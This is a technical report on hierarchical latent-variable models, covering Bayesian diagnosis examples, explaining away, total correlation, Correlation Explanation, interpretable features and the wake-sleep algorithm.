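# Hierarchical latent-variable models and interpretable features

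## Latent variables, layers and interpretable features

A hierarchical latent-variable model is a probability model that accounts for observed data using hidden quantities, and accounts for those using further hidden quantities in the layers above. Researchers have fitted such models to photographs, documents and recorded speech, and more recently to the internal activity of neural networks. The models are appealing partly because a stack of simple layers can describe very complicated data, and partly because the upper layers may come to represent things a person would recognise, such as the kind of scene in a photograph.

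A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a model that has to be inferred from the observed variables, which are the data. Williams (2011), in *Latent variable models and “deep” learning*, gives two reasons why a variable might be hidden. It may be a physical quantity that nobody measured, like the position of an object in a scene, or it may be a theoretical concept, like "general intelligence". The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that concept in 1904 to account for children's scores in exams such as Classics, French and English.

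### Inferring diseases from a symptom

Medical diagnosis has the same structure. The doctor observes symptoms, and the diseases behind them are latent. A standard teaching example is the fictitious chest clinic that the statisticians Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988 (MultiBUGS, *Asia*). *Bayesian networks in R with the gRain package* (Højsgaard, 2020) lists all its probabilities. Half the patients smoke. Lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers; bronchitis affects 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. Either disease can make a patient short of breath.

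Suppose a smoker is short of breath and does not have tuberculosis, the remaining cause in the example. The prior is the probability of each combination of diseases before the doctor learns of the symptom. The likelihood is the probability of the symptom given each combination. Multiplying the two for each combination and dividing by the sum of these products gives the posterior, the distribution of the latent variables given what the doctor has observed. Inference means computing this posterior.

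| Diseases present | Prior | Likelihood of breathlessness | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.098 |
| Lung cancer only | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| Bronchitis only | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.785 |
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.065 |

With $x$ for the observed data and $z$ for the latent variables, the calculation is

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_z p(x \mid z)\,p(z).$$

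Here $p(x)$ is 0.55, the sum of the fourth column. Observing the symptom raises the probability of bronchitis from 60% to 88% and of lung cancer from 10% to 15%.

A table of the posterior over two diseases has four rows, one for each combination, and every further disease doubles the number of rows. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) work with a real diagnostic model of about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms, signs and test results. Its priors come from data on about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013). The table for this model would have around $2^{600}$ rows, too many to fill in, so most methods in this field approximate the posterior. Many do so by maximising the ELBO,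 a computable lower bound on the log-probability of the data.

### Explaining and explaining away

Now suppose the clinic never asks about smoking. Across all its patients, 5.5% have lung cancer and 45% have bronchitis. If the diseases were independent, 2.48% of patients would have both (0.055 × 0.45), but 3.15% do. Smoking accounts for the whole excess. Among smokers, 6% have both diseases, which is exactly 0.1 × 0.6, and among non-smokers, 0.3% do, which is exactly 0.01 × 0.3, so the diseases are independent within each group. The average of 6% and 0.3% is the clinic's overall rate of 3.15%. The diseases are correlated across the clinic only because it mixes two groups with different rates.

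A parent variable explains why its children vary together. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this idea precise, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*. He held that when two simultaneous events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, an earlier common cause makes each of them more probable. The events are independent of each other both given that the cause is present and given that it is absent. Reichenbach said that such a cause "screens off" one event from the other.

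Entropy puts a number on how much there is to explain. The entropy of a variable measures its uncertainty in bits,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where the sum runs over the variable's possible values. It is zero for a certainty and one bit for a fair coin. In the clinic smoking has an entropy of 1 bit, bronchitis 0.993 and lung cancer 0.307. The last two add up to 1.300 bits, but the entropy of the two diseases taken jointly is 1.2975, slightly less, because knowing about one disease removes a little of the uncertainty about the other. The gap of 0.0025 bits is the total correlation of the two diseases. It is tiny here, since lung cancer is rare, and among smokers alone it is zero.

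Explaining away can occur when two causes share an effect. The causes may be independent beforehand, but they become dependent once the effect is observed. The smoker in the table had a 60% chance of bronchitis before the symptom appeared, whether or not he also had lung cancer. Once he is short of breath, the chance rises to 88%. If a scan then finds lung cancer, it drops to 66% (0.054 out of 0.082), because the cancer already accounts for the breathlessness.

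*Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion, 2013) gives the exact condition for this, called negative product synergy. One cause must multiply the probability of the effect by a smaller factor when the other cause is present than when it is absent. In the clinic, lung cancer multiplies the chance of breathlessness by seven in a patient without bronchitis (from 0.1 to 0.7) but by only 1.125 in a patient with it (from 0.8 to 0.9).

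The two effects can act in opposite directions on the same pair of variables. In Højsgaard's tables, when it is unknown whether a patient smokes, learning that the patient has lung cancer raises the probability of bronchitis from 45% to 57%, because it suggests that the patient smokes. If the patient is short of breath and has just returned from Asia (which raises the risk of tuberculosis), learning of the lung cancer lowers the probability of bronchitis from 81% to 63%, because the effect of the shared symptom, breathlessness, outweighs that of the shared cause, smoking.

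Explaining away is also a large part of what makes inference expensive. In the model that Jaakkola and Jordan study, each disease $j$ that a patient has gets its own independent chance $q_j$ of producing a given finding, and causes outside the model get a chance $q_0$. The finding is absent only if all of them fail:

$$p(\text{absent} \mid d) = (1-q_0)\prod_j (1-q_j)^{d_j},$$

where $d_j$ is 1 if the patient has disease $j$ and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side has one factor per disease. A doctor who learns that a finding is absent can therefore update each disease separately, and diseases that were independent stay so. A finding that is present has a probability of one minus this product, which does not split up in that way, and it ties together all the diseases that could have caused it. The cost of exact calculation grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of findings present.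 Their hardest test cases had a median of 36, and they estimated that an exact algorithm designed for this very model would take 50 years on average to solve the problem on the computers they had. More layers do not make this easier: Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, name explaining away as what makes inference difficult in densely connected networks with many hidden layers.

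### The layered model

The clinic has three levels, with symptoms at the bottom, diseases above them and smoking on top. In general a model has $L$ layers of latent variables, with $z_1$ nearest the data and $z_L$ at the top. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write its joint distribution as

$$p(x, z_1, \ldots, z_L) = p(x \mid z_1)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)\cdots p(z_{L-1} \mid z_L)\,p(z_L).$$

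Read from right to left, this gives a procedure for generating an example. We draw the top layer from its prior, then each lower layer given the one just drawn, and finally the data. In the clinic example, we draw whether the patient smokes, then the diseases at the rates for smokers or non-smokers, and then the symptoms given those diseases.

Models of this kind usually make two separate independence assumptions, which are easy to confuse. The formula contains only one of them, that each layer depends only on the layer directly above it. For example, once the doctor knows which diseases a patient has, knowing whether the patient smokes doesn't help predict breathlessness. If smoking also caused breathlessness other than through these diseases, the assumption would be false, and $p(x \mid z_1)$ would have to become $p(x \mid z_1, z_2)$.

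The other assumption concerns the inside of a layer. A unit is a single latent variable within a layer, and the units of a layer are independent of one another once the layer above is known:

$$p(z_l \mid z_{l+1}) = \prod_j p(z_{l,j} \mid z_{l+1}),$$

where $z_{l,j}$ is unit $j$ of layer $l$. A layer that meets this condition is a factorised layer. In the clinic it means that lung cancer and bronchitis are independent among smokers and independent among non-smokers. Polluted air that raised the rates of both diseases would break it, even if the diseases remained the only route from smoking to breathlessness. At the top there is no layer above to condition on, so the units of a factorised top layer are independent outright.

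The units can still be dependent in the posterior. For example, lung cancer and bronchitis are independent given whether the patient smokes, dependent if nothing is known, and dependent in a different way if the patient is known to be short of breath.

The diagnostic model with 600 diseases shows what adding a layer does. In its basic form, the diseases are the top layer, and the first assumption Henrion lists is that they are independent of one another. The older system from which the model derives had treated age and sex as findings, as though diseases caused them. Henrion and his collaborators moved both above the diseases and made the disease probabilities conditional on them. Old age can now explain why many diseases occur in the same patients, a pattern the basic form could not represent. Doctors can observe age and sex, and people chose to put them at the top. In the models covered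 in the rest of this report, the upper layers are hidden, and training determines what they represent.

Training might produce abstract features in the upper layers of a hierarchical model because those layers don't have to represent every detail. Valpola (2014), in *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning*, points out that a model with a single latent layer has to represent everything about the data in that layer. A unit for "a face" helps reconstruct a picture only if other units in the same layer represent the face's position, orientation and size. With several layers, the lower ones can keep these details and the upper ones can drop them.

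### What makes a feature interpretable

An expert names each unit in a hand-built medical model, but the units in a trained model have only numbers. A feature is what a unit stands for, judged by which inputs activate the unit and how changing it affects the output. Writers call features interpretable in three senses, which can be illustrated by a model that has learned one hidden unit from the clinic's records with the smoking column removed.

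People can name a unit from its activations. For example, a researcher might read the patient files that activate a unit most strongly, find that nearly all of them mention cigarettes, and label the unit "smoker". Much of the work on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, relies on such labels. Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* mentions features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states. The company, which has a stake in this question because it builds a rival kind of model, also objects that a readable feature may not explain the network it came from. It cites a comparison of features from trained and random autoencoders.

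**Changing the unit has the predicted effect.** If the unit represents smoking, switching it on and generating new patients should raise the rate of lung cancer from 1% to 10% and of bronchitis from 30% to 60%. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a language model built for this kind of test. Every prediction must pass through a layer of concepts that people can inspect and edit.

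**The unit matches a known factor of the data.** The researcher compares the unit with a smoking questionnaire that was not used in training. This sense of "interpretable" is the easiest to score but the hardest to apply widely, because someone must have recorded the right answer.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. A unit might follow the questionnaire closely even though the rest of the model doesn't use it. Another might have a clean, repeatable effect that nobody has a word for.

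Even a perfect fit to the data doesn't guarantee that a model's units can be named, affect the output or correspond to anything in the world. Lai and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the part of the model that produces $x$ is flexible enough to reproduce the data without using $z$. The best-fitting solution can then leave the posterior equal to the prior, so that the latent variables carry no information about the input and changing them has no effect on the output.

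A latent variable can explain the correlation between observed variables and still be the wrong one. For example, a model could replace smoking with an invented condition that 10% of the clinic's patients have. Lung cancer affects 19% of patients with the condition and 4% of the rest, while bronchitis affects 90% and 40%. The two diseases then occur, separately and together, at exactly the rates that smoking produces, and the condition screens them off from each other just as completely. No one could therefore distinguish the condition from smoking using only records of the two diseases.

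Researchers stack layers in the hope that successive layers will learn the concepts people use. In *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, Bengio argued that learning functions that represent high-level abstractions may require deep architectures. In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues treat concepts as latent variables in a hierarchy, with a dog's breed and the shape of its eyes at different levels of abstraction. But a hierarchy can fit the data without being the one that produced them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a variable can meet all of Reichenbach's conditions for a common cause without being one. *Natural Latents*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, starts from the possibility that two learners make identical predictions about the same environment but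 explain it with different latent variables.

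## How a factorised layer leaves its dependencies for the layer above

The units of a factorised layer are independent given the layer above, as lung cancer and bronchitis are once we know whether the patient smokes. If the units are dependent across the data, either the layer above accounts for that dependence or the model fits badly. We can measure in bits how much a model gains by representing something useful in the layer above, and in simple cases we can calculate the gain exactly.

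### Total correlation

The total correlation calculated for the two diseases extends to a layer with any number of units. For the first latent layer $z_1$, with units $z_{1,j}$,

$$TC(z_1) = \sum_j H(z_{1,j}) - H(z_1).$$

Total correlation is zero if the units are independent and positive otherwise. *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) credits Satosi Watanabe with introducing the measure in 1960. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that the name is a little unfortunate, because total correlation measures dependence of every kind. Two units can have an ordinary correlation of zero and still be dependent, for example if they tend to take extreme values at the same time.

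Total correlation is also a special case of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z)\log_2\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average number of extra bits needed to describe values drawn from $q$ with a code designed for $p$. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If $q(z_1)$ is the true joint distribution of the units and $p$ is the product of their separate distributions, the KL divergence equals the total correlation. Total correlation is therefore the average number of extra bits needed per example when the code treats dependent units as independent.

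### What a layer above can save

Variational methods replace the exact posterior with an approximation $q(z_1 \mid x)$, usually one that a neural network computes from the input. For a single input, the ELBO is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_1 \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z_1)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_1 \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_1)\right).$$

The first term measures how well the latent variables reproduce the input. The second is a penalty for using them, which grows as the posterior moves away from the prior.

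Averaging the charge over the dataset shows what it consists of. Let $q(z_1)$ be the aggregated posterior, the average of $q(z_1 \mid x)$ over all inputs, which records among other things which units tend to be active together. Inserting it into the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{q(z_1 \mid x)}{p(z_1)} = \log\frac{q(z_1 \mid x)}{q(z_1)} + \log\frac{q(z_1)}{p(z_1)},$$

and taking the average of both sides gives

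$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_1 \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_1)\right)\right] = I(x; z_1) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_1)\,\|\,p(z_1)\right).$$

*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) contains this proof and notes that Hoffman and Johnson had published an equivalent result in 2016. The first term on the right, $I(x; z_1)$, is the mutual information, the number of bits that the layer carries about the input. The prior affects only the second term. If the encoder and decoder (the networks that compute $q(z_1 \mid x)$ and $p(x \mid z_1)$) are fixed, learning the best prior means matching it to the aggregated posterior. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives the same result for a model of text.

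Now suppose that the prior treats the units as independent. Chen and colleagues show that the second term then splits again:

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z_1)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j p(z_{1,j})\Big) = TC(z_1) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_{1,j})\,\|\,p(z_{1,j})\right).$$

The last sum adds up the mismatches between individual units and their priors. For example, a unit might be active for 30% of inputs while its prior probability of being active is 50%. Changing that prior to 30% removes the mismatch without involving any other unit.

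The total correlation can't be removed in this way, because no set of separate priors will make two units vary together. A layer above can do it. With $z_2$ in place, the prior on the first layer becomes

$$p(z_1) = \sum_{z_2} p(z_2)\prod_j p(z_{1,j} \mid z_2),$$

which is a mixture of distributions that each have independent units. The mixture itself can be dependent, just as the clinic's patients were when smokers and non-smokers were counted together. So for a given encoder and decoder, a layer above can save at most the total correlation plus the separate mismatches, and if the units' own priors already fit, the total correlation is all there is to save.

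The highest layer has no layer above it to model the dependencies between its units. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) analyses the ELBO of a hierarchical variational autoencoder, a latent-variable model that uses neural networks as encoder and decoder. When the model has several layers and the units in the top layer are independent, the total correlation term appears at that layer.

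### Two units, a parent and a grandparent

If two binary units are each on half the time and agree in 90% of cases, then both are on in 45% of cases, both are off in 45%, and each of the two possible disagreements occurs in 5%. Each unit has an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is 1.469 bits, with 1 bit for the first unit and 0.469 for whether the second agrees with it. Encoding the pair with an independent prior takes 2 bits, which is 0.531 bits more than the joint entropy.

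A parent can remove the whole of this cost. Let the parent be on half the time, and let each unit copy it with probability $r$, separately from the other unit. The units agree if both copy the parent or if both fail to, so we need

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 = 0.9,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.947$. Given the parent, the units are independent, and together they have exactly the required distribution.

Once the parent's value is known, each unit takes only 0.298 bits to encode instead of 1, which saves 1.404 bits on the pair. But the parent is itself a latent variable, so by the identity above, it adds as many bits as the information it carries about the two units, which is 0.873 bits. The net saving is 1.404 − 0.873 = 0.531 bits, which is the total correlation.

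Information theorists call this pair the doubly symmetric binary source. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how little information a variable can carry and still make two others independent. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives his solution for this case, which is the parent just described. Wyner's minimum is always at least as large as the dependency itself, and here it is 0.873 bits, compared with 0.531 for the dependency. We also can't infer the parent from the units with certainty. If the units disagree, the parent is equally likely to be on or off, and even if both are off, there is about a 0.3% chance that the parent is on.

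Now add a second pair of the same kind, with its own parent, and suppose that the two parents agree in 80% of cases. The parents explain why the units within each pair agree, but they now depend on each other, so an independent prior on them is wrong for the same reason as before. Each parent has an entropy of 1 bit and their joint entropy is 1.722 bits, so their total correlation is 0.278 bits. A grandparent that each parent copies with probability 0.887 removes this dependence, which makes a third layer worthwhile here.

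The grandparent saves 0.28 bits on the parents when their posterior is held fixed. It improves the fit to the four bottom units by less, about 0.22 bits, because the units don't fully determine what can be inferred about their parents. One pair in ten disagrees, and such a pair provides no information about its parent. The total correlation of all four units is 1.28 bits, with 0.53 from each pair and 0.22 from the relation between the pairs. The two parents together therefore save almost five times as much as the grandparent, even though the parents agree in 80% of cases.

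Kong and colleagues apply the same reasoning to dogs, whose breed could explain why features of their eyes and nose depend on each other. If the higher-level concepts also depend on each other, the hierarchy continues until it accounts for all the dependence.

### Correlation Explanation

A method called Correlation Explanation (CorEx) makes this saving its whole objective. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, look for latent variables that leave as little total correlation as possible among the observed variables. For a latent layer $z_1$, the amount explained is

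$$TC(x; z_1) = TC(x) - TC(x \mid z_1),$$

where $TC(x \mid z_1)$ is the total correlation that remains after conditioning on $z_1$. With a single latent variable this equals $\sum_i I(x_i; z_1) - I(x; z_1)$, the sum of what the variable reveals about each observed variable minus what it reveals about all of them jointly. In the example above, the parent carries 0.702 bits about each unit and 0.873 about the pair, and 0.702 + 0.702 − 0.873 is again 0.531. Information that only one observed variable contains contributes equally to both parts of the formula and cancels out, so the method rewards a latent variable only for what several observed variables share.

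CorEx treats each latent variable as a probabilistic function of the data, without specifying how the latent variables generate the data. It improves these functions in rounds. In each round, the algorithm estimates how much information every latent variable shares with every observed one. It then shifts each observed variable towards the latent variable that is most informative about it, and recomputes the latent values for each example. Once the rounds converge, each observed variable belongs to one group with one latent parent. The most likely values of the parents then serve as the data for the next layer. This is a form of greedy layerwise training, since each layer is finished before the next one begins. The computation grows linearly with the number of observed variables, because it needs statistics on only one latent and one observed variable at a time.

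In their second paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan work out what each layer contributes. They define

$$TC_L(x; z_1) = \sum_i I(z_1; x_i) - \sum_j I(z_{1,j}; x),$$

and prove that

$$TC(x; z_1) = TC_L(x; z_1) + TC(z_1).$$

Whatever the first layer explains either counts as that layer's own contribution or reappears as total correlation among its units, where a second layer can explain it in turn. Applying this repeatedly gives a bound for a stack of $L$ layers, with $z_0$ standing for the data:

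$$TC(x) \ge \sum_{l=1}^{L} TC_L(z_{l-1}; z_l).$$

Each layer adds a term to the bound, and tightens it if the layer explains some of the dependence left by the layer below. Construction can stop when a new layer adds almost nothing, which means the units at the top are already nearly independent.

The clearest result comes from a personality questionnaire in which about ten thousand people rated fifty statements, such as "I am the life of the party". Psychologists wrote the statements to measure five traits: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. CorEx learned two levels. The first sorted the statements into five groups that matched the five traits exactly, although the number of groups was not set in advance. None of the standard methods that Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried recovered all five groups, even with the number set to five.

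Independent component analysis (ICA) came closest. It looks for combinations of the observed variables that are independent of one another, whereas CorEx looks for parents that make the observed variables independent, and those parents can be related. Extraversion and agreeableness are correlated, so the assumption that traits are independent is false.

This is good evidence that the method can recover shared causes, but the test was favourable. The questionnaire's designers had chosen statements that belong together, so the dependencies were strong and the correct groups were already known. Ver Steeg and Galstyan call the patterns that CorEx finds "low-hanging fruit", and they expected it to do relatively poorly on images unless someone built in assumptions about vision. Genes are a harder case because nobody designed their groups. *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*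 (2017) reports that CorEx's gene clusters showed four times more enrichment for known biology in gene databases than clusters from standard approaches.

### Independent sources and discarded details

The idea of stacking layers of independent units predates CorEx. Attias's *Learning a Hierarchical Belief Network of Independent Factor Analyzers*, from the late 1990s, addresses the limits of ICA, which has a single layer and assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources. In Attias's model, each layer has sources and outputs, and the outputs are linear mixtures of that layer's sources plus noise. Each source in the layer below depends on just one of these outputs, which shifts the source's distribution nonlinearly. A layer's sources are independent given the outputs of the layer above, so any dependency among them must come from the mixing in the layers above. The paper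 derives a variational learning algorithm for this model but reports no experiments.

Valpola's argument that upper layers can leave details to lower ones led him to the ladder network. This is an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from its internal activity, with shortcuts that pass details from encoder to decoder at every level. He tested it on artificial data made from sixteen sources in four groups. The sources were linearly uncorrelated, but the variances within a group rose and fell together, so when one source was far from zero, the others in its group were likely to be too. The first layer separated the four groups, and the second learned the variances that the members of each group shared.

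A variance is an abstract feature in that it indicates how strongly a group of sources is active but not the sign of any one of them, so it can't reconstruct the input alone. The second layer had ten units, too few to hold the sixteen first-layer activations as well. Valpola argues that it could learn the variances only because the shortcuts carried those activations separately. The experiment was small, and the data had exactly the two-level structure that the network was designed to find. Valpola called his results promising but preliminary.

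### When the layer above learns nothing useful

Saving bits doesn't require a meaningful parent. Several other arrangements describe the pair of units from the example just as cheaply.

| Arrangement | Parent | First unit | Second unit | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units, no parent | none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared parent, copied with probability 0.947 | 0.873 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 1.469 |
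| Parent identical to the first unit | 1 | 0 | 0.469 | 1.469 |
| No parent, second unit predicted from the first | none | 1 | 0.469 | 1.469 |
| No parent, second unit recoded as "differs from the first" | none | 1 | 0.469 | 1.469 |

Training that considers only the fit to the data has no reason to prefer the shared parent to the last three rows.

Karakasis and Saad note that two variables are always independent given a parent that equals one of them. Knowing the parent fixes that variable, and a fixed quantity can't depend on anything. A whole layer can do the same. Suppose two upper units copy the two below. The lower layer is then perfectly factorised given the upper layer, but the upper units agree in 90% of cases, as the lower ones did, and an independent prior at the top still needs 2 bits. In the notation of CorEx, the copied layer explains all the total correlation but contributes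 $TC_L = (1+1) - (1+1) = 0$. Copying has moved the dependency up one level, where a third layer could copy it again.

The model therefore needs something that discourages copying. A bottleneck, a layer with fewer units than the one below, can't copy every unit, though as the table shows, a single parent can still copy a single unit. Giving each parent more children makes such a copy less effective. If three units are all noisy copies of the same parent, replacing the parent with the first unit leaves about 0.09 bits of dependency between the other two. A penalty on the information that the parent carries also discourages copying, because the shared parent carries 0.873 bits and the copy carries 1 bit. Sparsity can also help by limiting how many connections or active units the model may use. CorEx limits connections by giving each observed variable a single parent. If it had as many parents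 as observed variables, and all of them were in use, every group would contain one variable and the objective would be zero.

If the conditional distribution $p(z_1 \mid z_2)$ isn't factorised and the model can predict the second unit directly from the first, the distribution captures their dependency and leaves nothing for a parent to explain. Valpola's shortcuts carry an extreme version of this risk. He points out that a decoder that receives a layer's own activity through a shortcut can copy it to the output without using any layer above. He avoided this by adding noise to the input, so that a copy would reproduce the noise and score badly.

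Letting the lower layer absorb some of the dependency can be useful, however. In another of Valpola's experiments, the data were mixtures of fifteen sources, and the hidden layer was supposed to find the ten that were non-Gaussian. When direct connections between the observed variables could account for all their linear correlations, the hidden units recovered the ten sources almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.98, where 1 means that a unit responds to only one source. Without those connections, the average after the same amount of training was 0.62, about what random units would score, because the hidden layer had used its capacity to represent the directions in which the data varied most. After roughly a hundred times as much training, the score was still only 0.87. What an upper layer learns therefore depends on what the layer below can't express, so a designer who wants a particular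 kind of feature at the top has to choose the lower conditional accordingly.

So far the lower units have been fixed, but if the whole model trains together, the encoder can reduce the total correlation itself by choosing different units. In the last row of the table, the second unit is redefined to be on only when its old value differs from the first unit's. The new unit is on 10% of the time, independently of the first, so the total correlation is zero and a parent would save nothing. The decoder can still recover the original pair exactly.

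Chen and colleagues encourage this deliberately with β-TCVAE, which multiplies the total correlation term in the ELBO by a factor greater than one. They want each unit to represent a separate property of the data. They tested the method on images of simple shapes and computer-generated faces, whose position, size, angle or lighting they knew. In models trained this way, lower total correlation went with a clearer match between single units and single properties. But in the main comparison the properties had been drawn independently, so independence was an appropriate goal. When the real factors are related, as with the personality traits, units that are forced to be independent can't match all of them. Training for independent units therefore conflicts with the goal of having informative layers above them, and a jointly trained model can achieve independence while leaving those layers less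 informative.

The encoder can also create dependencies that the data don't contain. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) explains that a flexible neural network approximating the posterior of a fixed model may get close to the exact posterior, but in doing so add extra correlation among the units in the aggregated posterior. A layer above would save bits by modelling that correlation too, even though it comes from the approximation.

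Even when we know that a picture shows a bicycle, its wheels, frame and handlebars still depend on one another, because they must be arranged to form a bicycle. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to criticise the usual layered models, which sample each part separately once the object is given and can therefore produce wheels detached from the frame.

A factorised layer can still model the bicycle, but only if the layer above contains much more than "bicycle". Suppose that wheels come in eight equally common sizes and that a bicycle's two wheels always match. Given only that the object is a bicycle, each wheel's size has an entropy of 3 bits and the two sizes have a joint entropy of 3 bits, so their total correlation is 3 bits. To remove it, the layer above has to specify the exact size. It also has to specify the angle of the frame, the direction of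 the light and anything else that several parts share. Valpola wanted higher layers to drop this kind of detail, but factorisation pushes it upwards whether or not anyone would call it a concept.

The alternative within the usual framework is to connect the parts directly to one another. Kong, Xie and colleagues reject this because it makes the graph very dense. They propose treating the bicycle as a selection variable, an effect of its parts that is present only when the parts fit together.

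## Training a stack of hidden layers

The calculations so far took the units and their parents as given. Hinton's *An efficient way to learn deep generative models* describes two problems that arise when a network of this kind has to learn them from data. One is inferring the hidden causes of the data, as in the clinic example. The other is learning, which means adjusting the connections so that the network becomes more likely to generate the observed data. Learning depends on inference because adjusting the connection from a cause to its effect requires knowing how often the cause was present when the effect occurred, and the cause is hidden.

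### Why exact inference is intractable

Many of the models in this section use units that are either on or off. The layer above sets the probability that a unit is on:

$$p(z_{l,j}=1 \mid z_{l+1}) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_k w_{kj}\, z_{l+1,k}\Big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

where $b_j$ is the unit's bias and $w_{kj}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $k$ above. Generating data is easy, because the layer is factorised and the model can draw each unit separately.

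Inferring causes from data is much harder than generating data from causes. Hinton and colleagues give an extreme example of explaining away, in which a house jumps because of either an earthquake or a truck. Each cause has a bias of −10, which makes it about 22,000 times more likely to be off than on. The house has a bias of −20 and each cause adds 20, so a single cause gives it an even chance of jumping. Once the house has jumped, the earthquake alone and the truck alone each have a posterior probability of almost 50%. The probability that both happened is about 0.005%, as is the probability that neither did.

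We can list every combination of two causes, but not every combination of the 600 diseases or of the 3,000 hidden units in the digit network described below. We can sample from the posterior without listing every combination, but this is typically very slow.

Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995), in *The Helmholtz Machine*, maximise the ELBO instead. Its distance from the true log-probability is

$$\log p(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right),$$

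where $z$ stands for all the hidden layers together and $q$ is the approximate posterior. The bound is exact only if $q$ is the true posterior.

### The Helmholtz machine and the wake-sleep algorithm

A Helmholtz machine has two sets of connections. Generative connections run downwards and define the model. Recognition connections run upwards and compute $q$ one layer at a time, treating the units of each layer as independent given the layer below. In 1995 Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal introduced the wake-sleep algorithm, which alternates between two phases, each using one set of connections to train the other.

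The wake phase starts from a real input. The recognition connections sample a state for every unit in $z_1$, then in $z_2$, and so on to the top. The algorithm treats these samples as if they were the true hidden states and changes only the generative weights:

$$\Delta w_{kj} = \varepsilon\, z_{l+1,k}\,(z_{l,j} - p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of being on that the layer above gives unit $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. If the unit is on more often than the layer above predicts, its connections from active units above get stronger. Since $q$ stays fixed, small steps of this kind raise the ELBO on average.

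The sleep phase uses no data. The algorithm samples the top layer from its biases and runs the generative connections down to produce an invented input. Because it has just generated the hidden states, it knows what they are, and it trains the recognition weights $r_{jk}$ to recover them:

$$\Delta r_{jk} = \varepsilon\, z_{l,j}\,(z_{l+1,k} - q_k),$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the recognition connections give unit $k$ in the layer above.

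This is convenient, but it optimises the wrong divergence. To raise the ELBO, the recognition weights should reduce the first of these two quantities, and the sleep phase reduces the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{model}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z \mid x)\right)\right].$$

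The inputs are sampled from the model, and early in training they look little like the data. The two distributions in the divergence are also swapped, which matters because a factorised $q$ usually can't match the posterior exactly.

In the jumping house example, the earthquake is on in half of the scenes the model generates where the house jumps, and so is the truck, so the sleep phase trains both recognition units to turn on with probability 0.5. Because the units are sampled independently, both turn on in 25% of cases and neither does in another 25%, although the true posterior gives each of these outcomes a probability of about 0.005%. The gap between the ELBO and the log-probability is 5.7 bits. A recognition network that always inferred the earthquake alone would have a gap of only 1 bit, but the sleep phase would train it away from that solution. Hinton and colleagues call this problem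 mode averaging.

The wake phase partly makes up for the limits of a factorised $q$. Among generative models that fit the data equally well, the ELBO for a given $q$ is higher for those whose true posterior is closer to $q$, so training favours models with nearly factorised posteriors.

The algorithm's inventors tested this on 4 × 4 images of bars. One hidden choice made all the bars in an image either vertical or horizontal, and further choices determined which bars were present. After training on two million examples, a network with eight units in the first hidden layer and one in the second reproduced the distribution almost exactly, and its posterior was only 0.08 bits from factorised. They had constrained the weights to the pixels to be positive, to encourage a solution that people could read. Without the constraint, the algorithm still found the correct distribution, but in a much more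 complicated form that needed more units in the second layer, so a good fit didn't ensure a readable hierarchy even in this toy problem.

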